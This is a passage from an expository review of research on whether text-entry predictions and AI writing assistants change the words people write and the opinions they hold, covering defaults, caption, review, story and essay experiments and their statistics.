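A writer will probably consider first whatever option she sees first, and this can affect her choice even if every option takes the same effort. Suppose the resident would be content with either "good" or "tolerable", and that "tolerable" would have come to her first. If "good" appears on the screen before she has thought of a word, she may take it without ever comparing it with "tolerable".

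Arnold and colleagues draw on attention research to explain how suggestions might change what people write. New items on a screen capture attention, so a relevant suggestion may displace the word the writer would have produced, while an irrelevant one may interfere with what she is holding in mind. This reasoning partly motivated their experiment, but they measured the captions, not where people looked or which words they had been about to write.

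There is much more evidence on defaults, the options that take effect if people do nothing. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) cites research on a retirement plan in which 86% of new employees signed up when the plan was the default, compared with 50% when it wasn't. It also cites an experiment in which 82% of participants chose to donate when donating was the default, 79% when there was no default and they had to choose, and 42% when not donating was the default. Compared with having no default, the default against donating lowered the rate by 37 percentage points, far more than the 3 points that the default in favour added.

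A meta-analysis of 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants, found an average effect of d = 0.68. The groups differed by about two thirds of a standard deviation, which is a large effect for a small change in presentation. The results varied a lot, and several studies found no significant effect while two found the opposite effect. Defaults worked better when people took them as a recommendation or as the status quo.

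The average could be too high if journals are more likely to publish positive results. This has been a serious problem in research on nudges, the wider group of interventions that change how people encounter their options without removing any. According to the research blog Data Colada, a meta-analysis of nudges reported an average effect of d = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) gives their corrected average as 0.04, and that of another critical reanalysis as −0.01.

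The evidence for defaults may well hold up despite this criticism. One of the critical letters argued that there was no reason to expect large and consistent effects from nudges, but it made an exception for defaults. Maier and colleagues also acknowledged that some nudges might work, in a passage quoted in PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging*. Data Colada argues that an average over such different interventions is meaningless. If so, neither 0.43 nor 0.04 is much help in estimating the effect of defaults, let alone the effect of a suggested word on a phone.

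Time pressure also seems to matter. *The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments, one of them preregistered and with a nationally representative sample, and a meta-analysis that added four pilot experiments. Defaults in favour of acting had a larger advantage when people had little time to decide, and a trivial advantage or none when they had more time. By analogy, a default might affect a hurried message more than a comment written slowly, although these experiments did not test writing.

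Autocorrect is the closest match to a default because it takes effect unless the writer rejects it, whereas inline completions and words in the bar need the writer's acceptance. Dasher doesn't preselect anything, though its largest box is the easiest to steer into. Joining a retirement plan is also a single decision with a form to fill in, while writing a short comment involves dozens of small decisions about words. The studies of defaults therefore make it plausible that presentation affects choices in text entry, but we can't use their percentages to estimate the size of that effect.

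### What it costs to read a suggestion

A suggestion makes writing easier only if it saves more work than it creates. Quinn and Zhai (2016), in *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction*, asked people to copy text with suggestions that were always visible, never visible, or visible only above a probability threshold. When the interface offered suggestions more readily, people pressed fewer keys and liked the interface better, but they took longer on average, because attending to the suggestions and using them took more time than pressing fewer keys saved.

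Quinn and Zhai's participants preferred an interface that took them longer to use, so the effort people want to avoid can't just be time, which is all the effort calculation measured. They may mind tapping more than reading, or be relieved not to have to spell. The resident might then take "good" from the bar even if she could type "tolerable" just as quickly. Li and Feit reached a similar view from earlier studies in which people used suggestions that didn't speed them up, and they included personal reliance in their simulated typist as a separate factor from efficiency.

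Arnold and colleagues found that suggestions made people faster overall at writing image captions, although the benefit shrank for faster typists and some of the fastest slowed down. Participants didn't have to look back and forth at a text to copy, and the model probably predicted unusually well because it had been trained on image captions. Participants' preferences agreed with Quinn and Zhai's result. When asked to pick the most helpful keyboard for accuracy, specificity and speed, they chose the one with constant suggestions 206 times and the one with none 20 times.

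Longer lists of predictions bring diminishing returns. Vertanen calculated how many keystrokes a hypothetical user would save on 4,567 sentences resembling those of people who use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC). A list of three predictions saved 56.6% of keystrokes, and a list of ten saved 64.5%. A real user would have to look through seven more words to gain those roughly eight percentage points.

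In Li and Feit's simulations, more accurate predictions encouraged typists to use suggestions more, but could also lead to overreliance and more failures. The best trade-off came at an accuracy of 60–70%. Because the typists were simulated, the exact range matters less than the possibility that people check a reliable system less carefully.

### When the model learns from accepted text

All the examples so far have treated the model's probabilities as fixed, but MacKay says Dasher's model "learns all the time". In the Enron simulation, learning from each person's earlier emails lowered the word error rate from 5.7% to 4.6%. However, if a model affects which words people enter and then learns from those words, it is partly learning from its own predictions.

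We can illustrate this with an urn containing six red balls, which stand for "good", and four blue balls, which stand for "tolerable". Someone draws a ball at random, writes the word it stands for, and puts the ball back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls represents the model's probability for "good", which starts at 0.6.

If the first ball is red, the share rises to 7/11, or 0.64. If it is blue, the share falls to 6/11, or 0.55. The average after one draw is still

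0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

and it stays at 0.6 however long the process goes on. Individual urns drift apart, however. A thousand people could start with identical models and end up with quite different ones, each of which settles down at its own level. In about a quarter of the urns, blue eventually gets ahead. Early draws matter most, because one extra ball makes a bigger difference among eleven than among a thousand.

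The people in this example have no preference and follow the model's probabilities. Suppose instead that a writer uses each word half the time, whatever the model predicts. After 100 uses, the expected share of red is (6 + 50) ÷ 110, or 0.51. This nearly corrects the model's error, because her choices didn't depend on its predictions.

The loop becomes more worrying if people choose the likelier word more often than its probability. For example, they might choose each word in proportion to the square of its share. If "good" has a share of 0.6 and the other word has 0.4, they choose "good" with a probability of 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69. After one use, the expected share of "good" rises from 0.60 to 0.61, and the gap tends to widen from there. In the long run, one word almost entirely replaces the other, usually the one that started ahead, although a few early choices can reverse the outcome.

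When people choose "good" again and again, the software's record of accepted words doesn't show whether they have a real preference for it or one that the interface helped to create.

The urn is an illustration and doesn't describe any particular keyboard. A real model has usually learned from so much text that one more use of "good" hardly affects it. The effect could be larger for rare words and personal phrases, because the model has few earlier examples of them. Much of what it learns about these will be right, such as a friend's surname. Researchers would have to measure how far any given system reinforces its own predictions.

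### The evidence on display size alone

None of the studies consulted here measured what people wrote when only the size of the options, or only the probability weighting, was varied. The claim that making an option larger changes which words a writer chooses is therefore based on reasoning about effort and attention, and on evidence from other interfaces.

This question is hard to answer mainly because text-entry researchers usually tell people what to write. Rough and colleagues gave their Dasher users sentences to reproduce, as did Pape and colleagues. This works well for comparing speeds, but the users don't choose the content, so the box sizes can't affect that choice. According to Arnold, every text-entry study at CHI 2019, a leading conference on human–computer interaction, used this kind of task.

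Arnold mentions one study that came closer. Baldwin and Chai (2012) let pairs of participants chat freely using keyboards that adjust the area in which a tap counts as hitting a key. This could have changed what people wrote, but the researchers did not examine whether it did. Such adjustments can be almost imperceptible, so any effect would probably have come from how the software interpreted taps, not from people noticing a bigger target.

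The caption experiment by Arnold and colleagues measured content, but it varied whether suggestions were visible and kept the keys the same size throughout. Experiments on inline completion also don't show whether enlarging a letter box changes what people write, because a completed sentence may introduce words the writer hadn't thought of, whereas a larger box makes a particular continuation quicker to reach.

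Researchers could test this directly with Dasher by randomly assigning people to one of two versions and asking them to comment on the same proposal. The versions would be identical except that the probabilities of two opposing words, such as "support" and "oppose", would be swapped. This would be better than comparing Dasher with a version that gives every letter equal space, which would slow down all writing and might shorten the comments as a result. If more people wrote "support" when it had the larger box, the weighting would have changed the text. The test wouldn't show whether effort or attention caused the change, because a larger box in Dasher is both quicker to enter and easier to see.

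## Do predictions change the words and content people write?

On average, suggestions changed what people wrote in experiments, although many of the effects were modest and some that researchers expected did not appear. In the experiments below, people composed their own text while researchers varied whether suggestions appeared or what they contained. The interfaces were word bars, phrase suggestions and inline completions. None enlarged likely options as Dasher does, so the results may not apply to Dasher.

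### More predictable captions

Arnold and colleagues designed the caption experiment from the last section to test whether a keyboard's suggestions affect which words people choose. They called a word predictable if the keyboard would have offered it as one of three suggestions before the writer typed its first letter. Software can check this for any finished text, so the measure works just as well for captions that people wrote without suggestions.

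The 109 participants each wrote four captions with each version of the keyboard. Their captions had fewer unpredictable words with constant suggestions than without suggestions, averaging 5.6 and 6.7 respectively (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.7 to 1.6 words). The average number of predictable words hardly changed, at 8.3 with suggestions and 7.9 without.

One possible explanation is that writers skip a word, like "green" in "green tennis court". Another is that they substitute one, accepting "man" when it appears on the screen instead of typing "hitter". Arnold and colleagues looked for opportunities to skip in captions that people had written without suggestions. In 69% of them, there was at least one point where the keyboard would have offered the word after the next one. Opportunities to skip were therefore common, but this doesn't show that people took them.

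The measure counts tapped and typed words the same way, so the experiment can't separate the two. Skipping would be especially hard to find in a log of accepted suggestions. If a writer taps "tennis" and leaves out "green", the log contains "tennis", which she was going to use anyway, but not "green".

The software encouraged 48 participants to repeat a practice round because they had ignored the suggestions. Arnold and colleagues don't claim that commercial keyboards have effects of this size.

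### Sentiment and topics

Text suggestions can be biased towards an opinion even if nobody intended it. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (*Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, 2018) pointed out that online reviews are mostly positive, averaging 3.6 stars out of 5 for restaurants on Yelp and 4.2 for products on Amazon. They trained a model on equal numbers of reviews with each star rating and compared its phrases with what reviewers had written. Judges found the model's phrase more positive in 164 of 263 comparisons of phrases that began a sentence. Single-word suggestions showed no clear bias.

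The researchers then asked 38 people to write four restaurant reviews each, using a keyboard that offered phrases, favouring positive ones for two reviews and negative ones for the other two. Judges rated the positive content of each sentence from 0 to 2. The average was 1.22 with the positive phrases and 0.98 with the negative ones, a gap about three quarters as large as the difference that one extra star made.

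Neither the amount of negative content nor the change in the writers' star ratings differed significantly. This may be because the "negative" phrases, though less positive than the others, were still slightly above neutral in average sentiment.

The study had no group without suggestions, so the positive phrases may have made reviews more positive, the negative phrases may have made them less positive, or both. The results also don't distinguish text people accepted from text they typed. A suggested phrase can also remind someone of the service or the prices, which they then describe in their own words. The results stayed the same when the researchers excluded people who had tapped suggestions for more than 90% of a review, so a few careless participants do not explain them.

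In later experiments, people wrote more positive reviews with a positively skewed model and more negative ones with a negatively skewed model, according to *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2026). The paper cites *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022) among these studies.

*AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation* (Poddar, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) studied topics instead of sentiment. In an online experiment, the researchers had people introduce themselves with help from a model adjusted to favour particular topics. They concluded that such systems may change what their users talk about. *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (2024) describes the result as an effect of adopting the suggestions, which leaves open whether people also typed about the suggested topics without accepting any text.

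*Reactive Writers* provides the best evidence on that point. The topics suggested to people predicted the topics they wrote about, even when the suggested text they accepted was excluded. There is a reason for caution about this evidence, described in the first section.

### Gender stereotypes in stories

Baumler and Daumé asked 414 people to write seven short stories each on a simulated phone keyboard. Of the participants, 340 saw up to three suggested words at a time and 74 saw none. Each story began with a fixed opening, such as "I went to the doctor yesterday. The doctor said that". For each story, the researchers prompted the language model either to follow a stereotype, for example by suggesting "he" for the doctor, or to go against it.

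The table gives the ratio of stereotypical to counter-stereotypical characters in the stories where writers could choose the character's gender. This is the ratio of men to women for the first three characters, and of different-sex to same-sex couples for the last two.

| Character | No suggestions | Stereotypical suggestions | Counter-stereotypical suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective's partner | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
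| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Person marrying Joe | 12.0 | 11.2 | 3.0 |
| Person marrying Sherry | 5.7 | 8.3 | 1.4 |

Stereotypical suggestions made no statistically significant difference to any of these characters. The ratio for presidents rose from 14.7 to 34.3, but the comparison group had only 74 people, and a ratio of 14.7 works out to 44 men and three women. One or two more women would have changed it considerably. The stories also had little room to become more stereotypical, so this null result doesn't show that such suggestions are harmless.

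Counter-stereotypical suggestions had a significant effect in every case except Joe's wedding. For the detective's partner, the effect on the share of women was d = 0.59. Stereotypical characters still remained more common throughout, although the model never suggested them in these stories.

Part of the reason is that writers rejected many of the suggestions. They were less likely to accept a word that would make the detective's partner or the president a woman than one that would make the character a man. In the president stories, writers also sometimes accepted one part of a suggestion and rejected another. When the model suggested a threatening woman, people wrote more female presidents than without suggestions, but made them benevolent. Only 8 of the 162 stories with threatening suggestions had a threatening president of either gender.

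Baumler and Daumé measured both the words people accepted and the finished stories, because seeing a suggestion might influence a writer who doesn't take it. When the model suggested a trustworthy woman as the detective's partner and writers used their own words instead, 27.4% of those replacements still led to a female partner, compared with 12.9% when it suggested an untrustworthy woman. But people without suggestions also made a trustworthy partner a woman more often than an untrustworthy one. The writers may therefore have been following their own habits, and it is hard to say how much the rejected suggestions influenced them.

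These results suggest that developers would have difficulty getting a particular outcome by adjusting the model. About 26% of detectives in the United States are women. Baumler and Daumé estimate that if a model suggested female detectives at that rate, only about 18% of the detectives in people's stories would be women, and that it would have to suggest them 52% of the time to reach 26%. Both estimates come from drawing a straight line between the two extremes they tested. A keyboard that listed "he" and "she" side by side might well have a different effect.

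The University of Chicago describes research in which suggestions had a larger effect. People evaluated employees called John and Jennifer, and offered Jennifer a lower salary than John when the writing suggestions were neutral or emphasised warmth. The gap largely disappeared when the suggestions emphasised analytical ability and confidence. Pay decisions can't be compared directly with counts of characters in stories, but this result is a reason not to assume that counter-stereotypical suggestions always have only a limited effect.

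### Indian and American writers

In the studies so far, the researchers mostly steered the model on purpose. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, used GPT-4o without steering its suggestions. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States and randomly assigned each person to write with or without inline completions of up to ten words. Everyone wrote in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

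The model always suggested pizza or sushi first for food and Christmas first for festivals, but it offered Indian suggestions once the text had an Indian context.

The researchers converted each essay into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, then calculated how similar the lists were. The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them (d = 0.44). The Indian essays seem to account for most of this change. Suggestions moved Indian essays toward unaided American ones (d = 0.22) more than they moved American essays toward unaided Indian ones (d = 0.12).

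The reported p-values make this result look more certain than it is. The main comparison treats 6,960 pairs of essays as independent observations, but only 118 people wrote the essays, and each essay appears in many pairs.

The researchers also trained a simple program to tell whether an Indian or an American had written an essay. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% without suggestions to 83.5% with them. For the leave emails alone, it fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the emails written with suggestions. The drop for the emails suggests that the change went beyond the names of foods and festivals, since the emails gave people little reason to mention either.

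There was much less evidence that Indian participants changed what they chose to write about:

- Three of 36 people with suggestions wrote about sushi, compared with none of 24 without them.
- Christmas was the favourite festival of 13.9% with suggestions and 12.5% without.
- With suggestions, 44% chose an Indian public figure, compared with 54% without.

Differences like these could easily arise by chance in groups this small. No Indian participant ended up writing about the first celebrity the model suggested.

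The descriptions changed more noticeably. People who wrote about Diwali without suggestions often mentioned acts of worship and other religious details, while those with suggestions tended to write about sweets, presents and family gatherings. These details are accurate but could describe many other festivals.

Much of the effect probably came from the suggestions participants accepted. They accepted only 12% of the suggestions they saw, but these made up about half the characters in their finished essays (53% for Indians and 42% for Americans). "Finds you well" was among the most common suggestions for the email, and sharing that phrase makes two emails more alike. Agarwal and colleagues compared whole essays, so their results do not show whether the text participants typed themselves also changed.

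### Spelling, speed and writing in a second language

Suggestions also help people avoid typos. In the caption experiment, 73 captions written without suggestions contained typos, compared with 24 written with constant suggestions. The keyboard had no autocorrect, so the benefit might be smaller on a modern phone.

In Agarwal and colleagues' study, Indian participants took an average of 180 seconds per task with suggestions and 278 without, a saving of 35%, while Americans saved 30%. The Indian participants accepted more suggestions than the Americans to save this time, and they edited accepted text in slightly more of their tasks. Grammatical errors fell significantly in the American essays but not in the Indian ones, so the researchers argue that corrected grammar can't fully explain why the essays became more alike.

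The Indian participants' vocabulary also became more varied with suggestions, reaching about the same level as the Americans'. Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a sign of convergence on American style, though a teacher of English might call it an improvement. Both descriptions fit the data, because each writer's text can become more varied while the texts of different writers become more similar.

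People who know less English tend to rely on suggestions more. In Baumler and Daumé's study, writers with elementary English overrode suggestions less often than any other group. They also describe a similar result from *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions* (2021), in which non-native speakers' reliance grew faster than native speakers' as the number of suggestions increased.

These writers may rely on the suggestions because they supply words the writers wanted but couldn't recall or spell, or because the writers find it harder to notice when a phrase isn't quite what they meant. Each explanation is probably true for some people some of the time.

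Comparisons with unaided writing are also harder to interpret for these writers, because what they write unaided isn't always what they want to say. If the resident commenting on the street closure is writing in her second language, she may write "good" because she doesn't know "tolerable". A suggestion that changes her text could then bring it closer to what she meant.

Suggestions did not affect the length of the stories in Baumler and Daumé's study, so the shortening that Arnold and colleagues found may be specific to captions. Baumler and Daumé also cite a study in which writers' experience with a model in another language affected how much they relied on its English suggestions, but not how persuasive their texts were.

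### When a model rewrites the text

Many people now finish a draft and then ask a model to improve it. Findings about predictions during typing may not apply to this kind of rewriting. Someone who sees a suggestion while typing decides about a few words at a time and writes the next sentence knowing what she has accepted. A rewriting tool can change every sentence at once, including those the writer was happy with, and she has to compare the two versions to see what changed.

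Rewriting is easier to study in one respect, because researchers can compare the new version directly with the original.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave large language models essays that people had written in 2021, before such models were widely used, and asked for revisions based on comments from human readers. The revisions changed the essays' content and meaning considerably. The models altered the meaning significantly even when the researchers asked them to correct only the grammar.

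In a separate experiment, the researchers observed how people write with a model. Extensive use increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on the question they were supposed to answer by nearly 70%. This figure is relative, so it could mean a rise from 10% to 17% of essays or from 40% to 68%. If participants chose how heavily to use the model, those with weaker opinions may have used it more, which could explain part of the increase.

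Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, examined the direction of such changes. They gave models from several providers human-written texts on contested topics and asked for improved social media posts. According to a summary by the Oxford Internet Institute, where the research took place, the models shifted the posts' positions even when instructed to preserve the original meaning. The models tended to shift posts in the same direction, for example towards gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty.

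The company that runs a platform can also bias a model through its instructions. The researchers recreated an X feature that uses the model Grok to explain posts to readers, and tested it on posts about abortion. Grok was more supportive of pro-life posts than of pro-choice ones. By removing X's instructions one at a time, the researchers traced the difference to a single line, which told Grok to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary". This feature explains posts rather than helping people write them, but instructions can also steer writing suggestions. Baumler and Daumé, for example, used a prompt to make their word bar follow or oppose a stereotype.

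### When many people use similar models

An influence that hardly matters in one text may matter more when thousands of people write with the same model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five arguments about the street closure and each resident's comment makes one of them. If all five are equally common, the chance that two randomly chosen comments make the same argument is

5 × 0.2² = 0.20

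Now suppose that everyone uses a model that favours air quality. The share of comments about air quality rises to 36%, and each of the other arguments falls to 16%. The chance of a match becomes

0.36² + 4 × 0.16² = 0.23

If there were instead five models, each favouring a different argument and each used by a fifth of the residents, every argument would still make up 20% of the comments. The chance of a match would stay at 0.20, even though the models influenced each resident just as strongly. Comments become more alike when the models favour the same arguments. The models in the Oxford study had similar biases, so people who choose different products may still be influenced in much the same way.

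There is some experimental evidence that ordinary suggestions make people's writing more similar. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, essays became more similar both within each country (d = 0.26 for the Indian essays and d = 0.33 for the American ones) and between the two countries. Baumler and Daumé describe an earlier study by Padmakumar and He in which the similarity of people's argumentative essays depended on which model they had used and how varied its suggestions were, so some loss of variety may be avoidable.

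Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* that language is losing variety as people turn to large language models. Their work, like that of Abdulhai and colleagues and Tsirtsis and colleagues, largely concerns rewriting by a model, so we can't tell from it how much variety is lost when people accept a suggested word or phrase while typing. The loss could well be smaller, since writers still produce much of the text themselves.

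Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated how biased rewriting might affect public opinion. They used data on real connections between people on X and Facebook, and modelled how opinions would change as people read one another's altered posts. In the simulations, small changes in individual posts accumulated and gradually shifted opinion across the network.

The size of such a shift depends heavily on how much the simulated people trust what they read. Suppose that everybody's support for a policy starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and that a tool makes every post 1 point more supportive than its author is. In each round, people form a new opinion that gives a weight of 20% to their starting view and 80% to the average post. Support stops rising when

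support = 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × (support + 1)

which gives 54. A change of 1 point in each post has raised average support by 4 points. If people give their starting view a weight of 50%, support settles at 51. If they give it no weight at all, support goes up by a point in every round until it reaches the end of the scale.

The example also assumes that everyone uses the tool. If only half of the posts went through it, the increase would be half as large. Outside a simulation, people also hear from friends, newspapers and campaigners who may argue for the opposite view. The Oxford result therefore shows how small biases could add up across a network, but it doesn't measure any change in real public opinion.

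## Can predictions change what the writer believes?

Two studies found that predictions can change what writers believe, at least for a short time. In both, people wrote with inline completions from a language model that the researchers had instructed to take one side. These participants then reported opinions closer to that side than people who had written alone. Neither study tested a word bar or a display like Dasher's.

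### Essays on social media

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences in a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society. They chose a topic on which people had mixed views that were not too entrenched. They randomly assigned 507 people to write alone, 508 to write with a model that favoured social media and 491 with a model that criticised it. *Reactive Writers* later reanalysed the data from this experiment.

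Grey text appeared at the cursor about a second and a half after a writer paused. It arrived letter by letter, as if somebody were typing it, and continued until the model had suggested at least two sentences. Each press of Tab accepted one word.

The software inserted a hidden instruction before each person's text, telling GPT-3 to explain why social media is good or why it is bad. When a writer argued strongly for the other side, the model still continued her argument, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before her latest sentence. With both in place, 86% of the complete sentences that the model suggested supported the intended side, compared with 62% when it finished a sentence that the writer had begun.

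To measure the views expressed in the posts, the researchers had 500 judges label the sentences as arguing that social media is good, bad, both or neither. To measure the views the writers held, they asked them in a questionnaire, "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" The question did not come directly after the essay, so that the writers would be less likely to guess the study's purpose.

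People who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and that it is bad in 38%. The favourable model made people 2.04 times more likely to argue that it is good, and the critical model made them 2.0 times more likely to argue that it is bad. These estimates come from a logistic regression, so they are probably ratios of odds. If so, the favourable model raised the share of positive sentences from 28% to about 44%, rather than to the 57% that a ratio of probabilities would give. On a scale from −1 to 1, each model moved the average opinion in the posts by about 0.29 (d = 0.5).

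Some of the effect on the posts came from convenience. Participants earned $1.50 for a task that took six minutes on average, so they had a reason to accept whatever text was suggested. The effect was larger among people who finished in under 160 seconds (0.38), but it was still 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. The researchers did not control how long people took, so the slower writers may also have differed in other ways, such as caring more about the topic. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and about a quarter of participants accepted none.

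The effect on people's own views was smaller. In the questionnaire, 35% of those who had written alone said social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable model (d = 0.22). The critical model had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19).

Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask what people had thought before the task, because people who have just stated a view may feel bound to defend it. The model influenced these answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation, perhaps because some people remembered their old opinion as closer to their new one. The experiment can therefore show that the groups ended up with different opinions, but not which people changed their minds.

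### Did the writers notice?

Most participants did not notice the model's bias. Of those whose view the model contradicted, 30% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, while more than half said they were. Of those whose view it supported, only 10% noticed the imbalance.

People also tended to say that the model had not affected them. About 34% of those whose opinion its suggestions supported said that it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about 20% of those whose opinion its suggestions opposed. The favourable model raised agreement by a net ten people in every hundred, so most people may have kept their original opinion. Some of those who denied any influence were presumably right, but we can't identify them by comparing groups.

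The participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted and answered accordingly. This probably doesn't explain much of the shift, because only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions when asked about the study's purpose.

### Testing, the death penalty and other public issues

The second study, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, appeared in Science Advances in March 2026. Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University led it, and four of its six authors had also worked on the 2023 experiment. The figures below come from news coverage, mainly Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026).

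In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing. One group wrote without assistance. Another saw inline completions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. Folhapress' *Em teste, sugestões de IA em texto influenciam opinião de autores* (2026) quotes, in Portuguese, a suggestion that the tests are an efficient and objective way to assess students. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments, then wrote without suggestions. The final questionnaire included unrelated topics to disguise its purpose.

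The people who wrote with suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than those who wrote alone. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the scale ran from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes", with 3 for "not sure". The average would shift this much if nearly half the group moved one point and everyone else stayed put. If answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, which is only a guess, the effect would be just under d = 0.4, nearly twice as large as in the 2023 experiment.

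The second experiment measured change more directly. The researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task, which gave them time to forget their exact answers. Each person then wrote about one of four issues. The model, this time GPT-4, suggested text opposing the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions, and supporting genetically modified crops and fracking. Because some of these positions are liberal and others conservative, the results probably don't just reflect a general political drift among the participants.

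Again, the people who saw suggestions moved towards the model's position, while the opinions of those who wrote alone did not shift. These issues are more divisive than the benefits of social media, so the effect isn't limited to questions on which few people have firm views. But an average across four issues could hide differences between them, such as a large shift on fracking and a small one on the death penalty.

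Folhapress reports that, among people given suggestions, 30.8% in the first experiment and 35.3% in the second accepted none. Their opinions shifted as well, and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports that this happened across all the topics. The fact that someone accepted no suggestions therefore doesn't show that the suggestions had no influence.

It is harder to say how much the suggestions shifted the opinions of people who didn't use them. The researchers randomly assigned who saw suggestions, but participants chose whether to use them. Those who refused may have been more opposed to the model's position from the start, as in the 2023 experiment, where people who disagreed with the model accepted less of its text. Comparing them with everyone who wrote alone would then understate the shift. The same comparison could overstate it if some of them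 ignored the suggestions because they already agreed with the model and had plenty to say. Researchers can check for these initial differences in the second experiment, which recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier, but not in the first.

### Why warnings did not help

About three quarters of the people who saw suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. The researchers had expected that pointing out the bias would reduce its effect, since similar interventions have had some success against misinformation. In the second experiment, they warned some participants before the task and debriefed others straight after it, but neither reduced the shift.

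The wording of a warning could matter a good deal. Science News likens the study's warning to the notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes", whereas Naaman describes telling people that the model would be, or had been, biased. A general notice about mistakes might prompt a writer to check facts, but to correct for bias she would need to know which side the model favoured, and probably which arguments it left out.

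*Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) offers the explanation that recognising a bad suggestion is a different skill from noticing that one's whole view of a problem has shifted. Suppose the resident commenting on the street closure knows that her software favours the plan. She can reject a sentence about cleaner air because it exaggerates, but she may still spend the next ten minutes thinking about air quality and never consider the bus route.

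Requarth also describes a 1997 experiment by B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass in which people played a guessing game with a computer that praised them. Those who knew the praise had nothing to do with how well they played still rated their own performance higher, and thought the computer more competent, than people who got neutral feedback did. The experiment shows that people can know a message is unreliable and still respond to it, though it is only a loose parallel because flattery is quite different from political argument.

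A debriefing comes too late to change what someone thought about while writing. If the resident learns afterwards that the suggestions were one-sided, she still has the arguments she wrote down, and she can't easily work out what she would have believed without them. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings might work better alongside the suggestions. The experiments didn't test this, so they don't show that every kind of warning would fail.

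### Why might opinions follow the text?

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify a psychological cause. She offered three possibilities, all starting from the fact that the suggestions made people's writing more biased. Suppose the resident was lukewarm about closing the street, but the suggestions led her to write a comment in favour.

- *Cognitive dissonance* is the discomfort of holding a view that conflicts with one's own behaviour. She has publicly supported the plan, so she becomes more favourable to it in order to remove the conflict.
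- *Self-perception* means working out one's own opinion from one's behaviour, much as an observer would. She reads her comment, sees that it supports the plan and concludes that she must be in favour.
- *Biased scanning* means thinking mainly about one side of a question. When the questionnaire asks for her opinion, the arguments for the plan come to mind first because she has just been writing about them.

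These explanations imply different results. Dissonance requires a conflict with an existing opinion, so it can't explain much if the writer had none. Self-perception should work best in that case. If biased scanning is responsible, the shift may fade once the arguments are no longer fresh in her mind, unless she has come to believe them for other reasons.

An experiment without AI provides some evidence on dissonance. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 people through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Sleegers et al. (2024), in *When replication fails*, call it the largest study of cognitive dissonance to date. Two groups of students wrote arguments for higher tuition fees at their own university, a policy that hardly any student favours. The experimenters first reminded one group that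 the task was voluntary and simply told the other to do it. A third group wrote about a neutral topic.

According to dissonance theory, students given a choice should change their opinions more, because they can't blame the essay on the instructions. These students did feel freer to refuse, but their opinions didn't change detectably more. Support for higher fees rose by an average of 1.00 points among students with a choice, 0.97 among those without one, and 0.47 among those given the neutral topic. After the task, students who argued for higher fees by choice supported them more than those who wrote the neutral essay (d = 0.26).

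Vaidis and colleagues conclude that this type of experiment may not provide robust evidence for dissonance. Sleegers is somewhat more positive. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, he says the difference from the neutral essay tends to support the theory's core hypothesis. Students who argued for higher fees also reported feeling more conflicted than those with the neutral topic, whether or not they had a choice. Students without a choice still felt some freedom to decline, rating it 4.44 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 6.50 for those with a choice.

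This result is also hard to explain by self-perception. An essay written on an experimenter's instructions is poor evidence of what the writer believes, so she should infer less from it. Biased scanning fits more easily, since both groups had to think of arguments for higher fees. This evidence is indirect, however, because nobody told the participants in the AI experiments which side to take.

The effect of d = 0.26 is close to the effects of about 0.2 in the 2023 experiment. The measures and topics differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But it suggests that writing one-sided arguments without a language model is enough to produce a shift of roughly this size. If so, the suggestions could matter mainly because they lead people to write such arguments without being asked.

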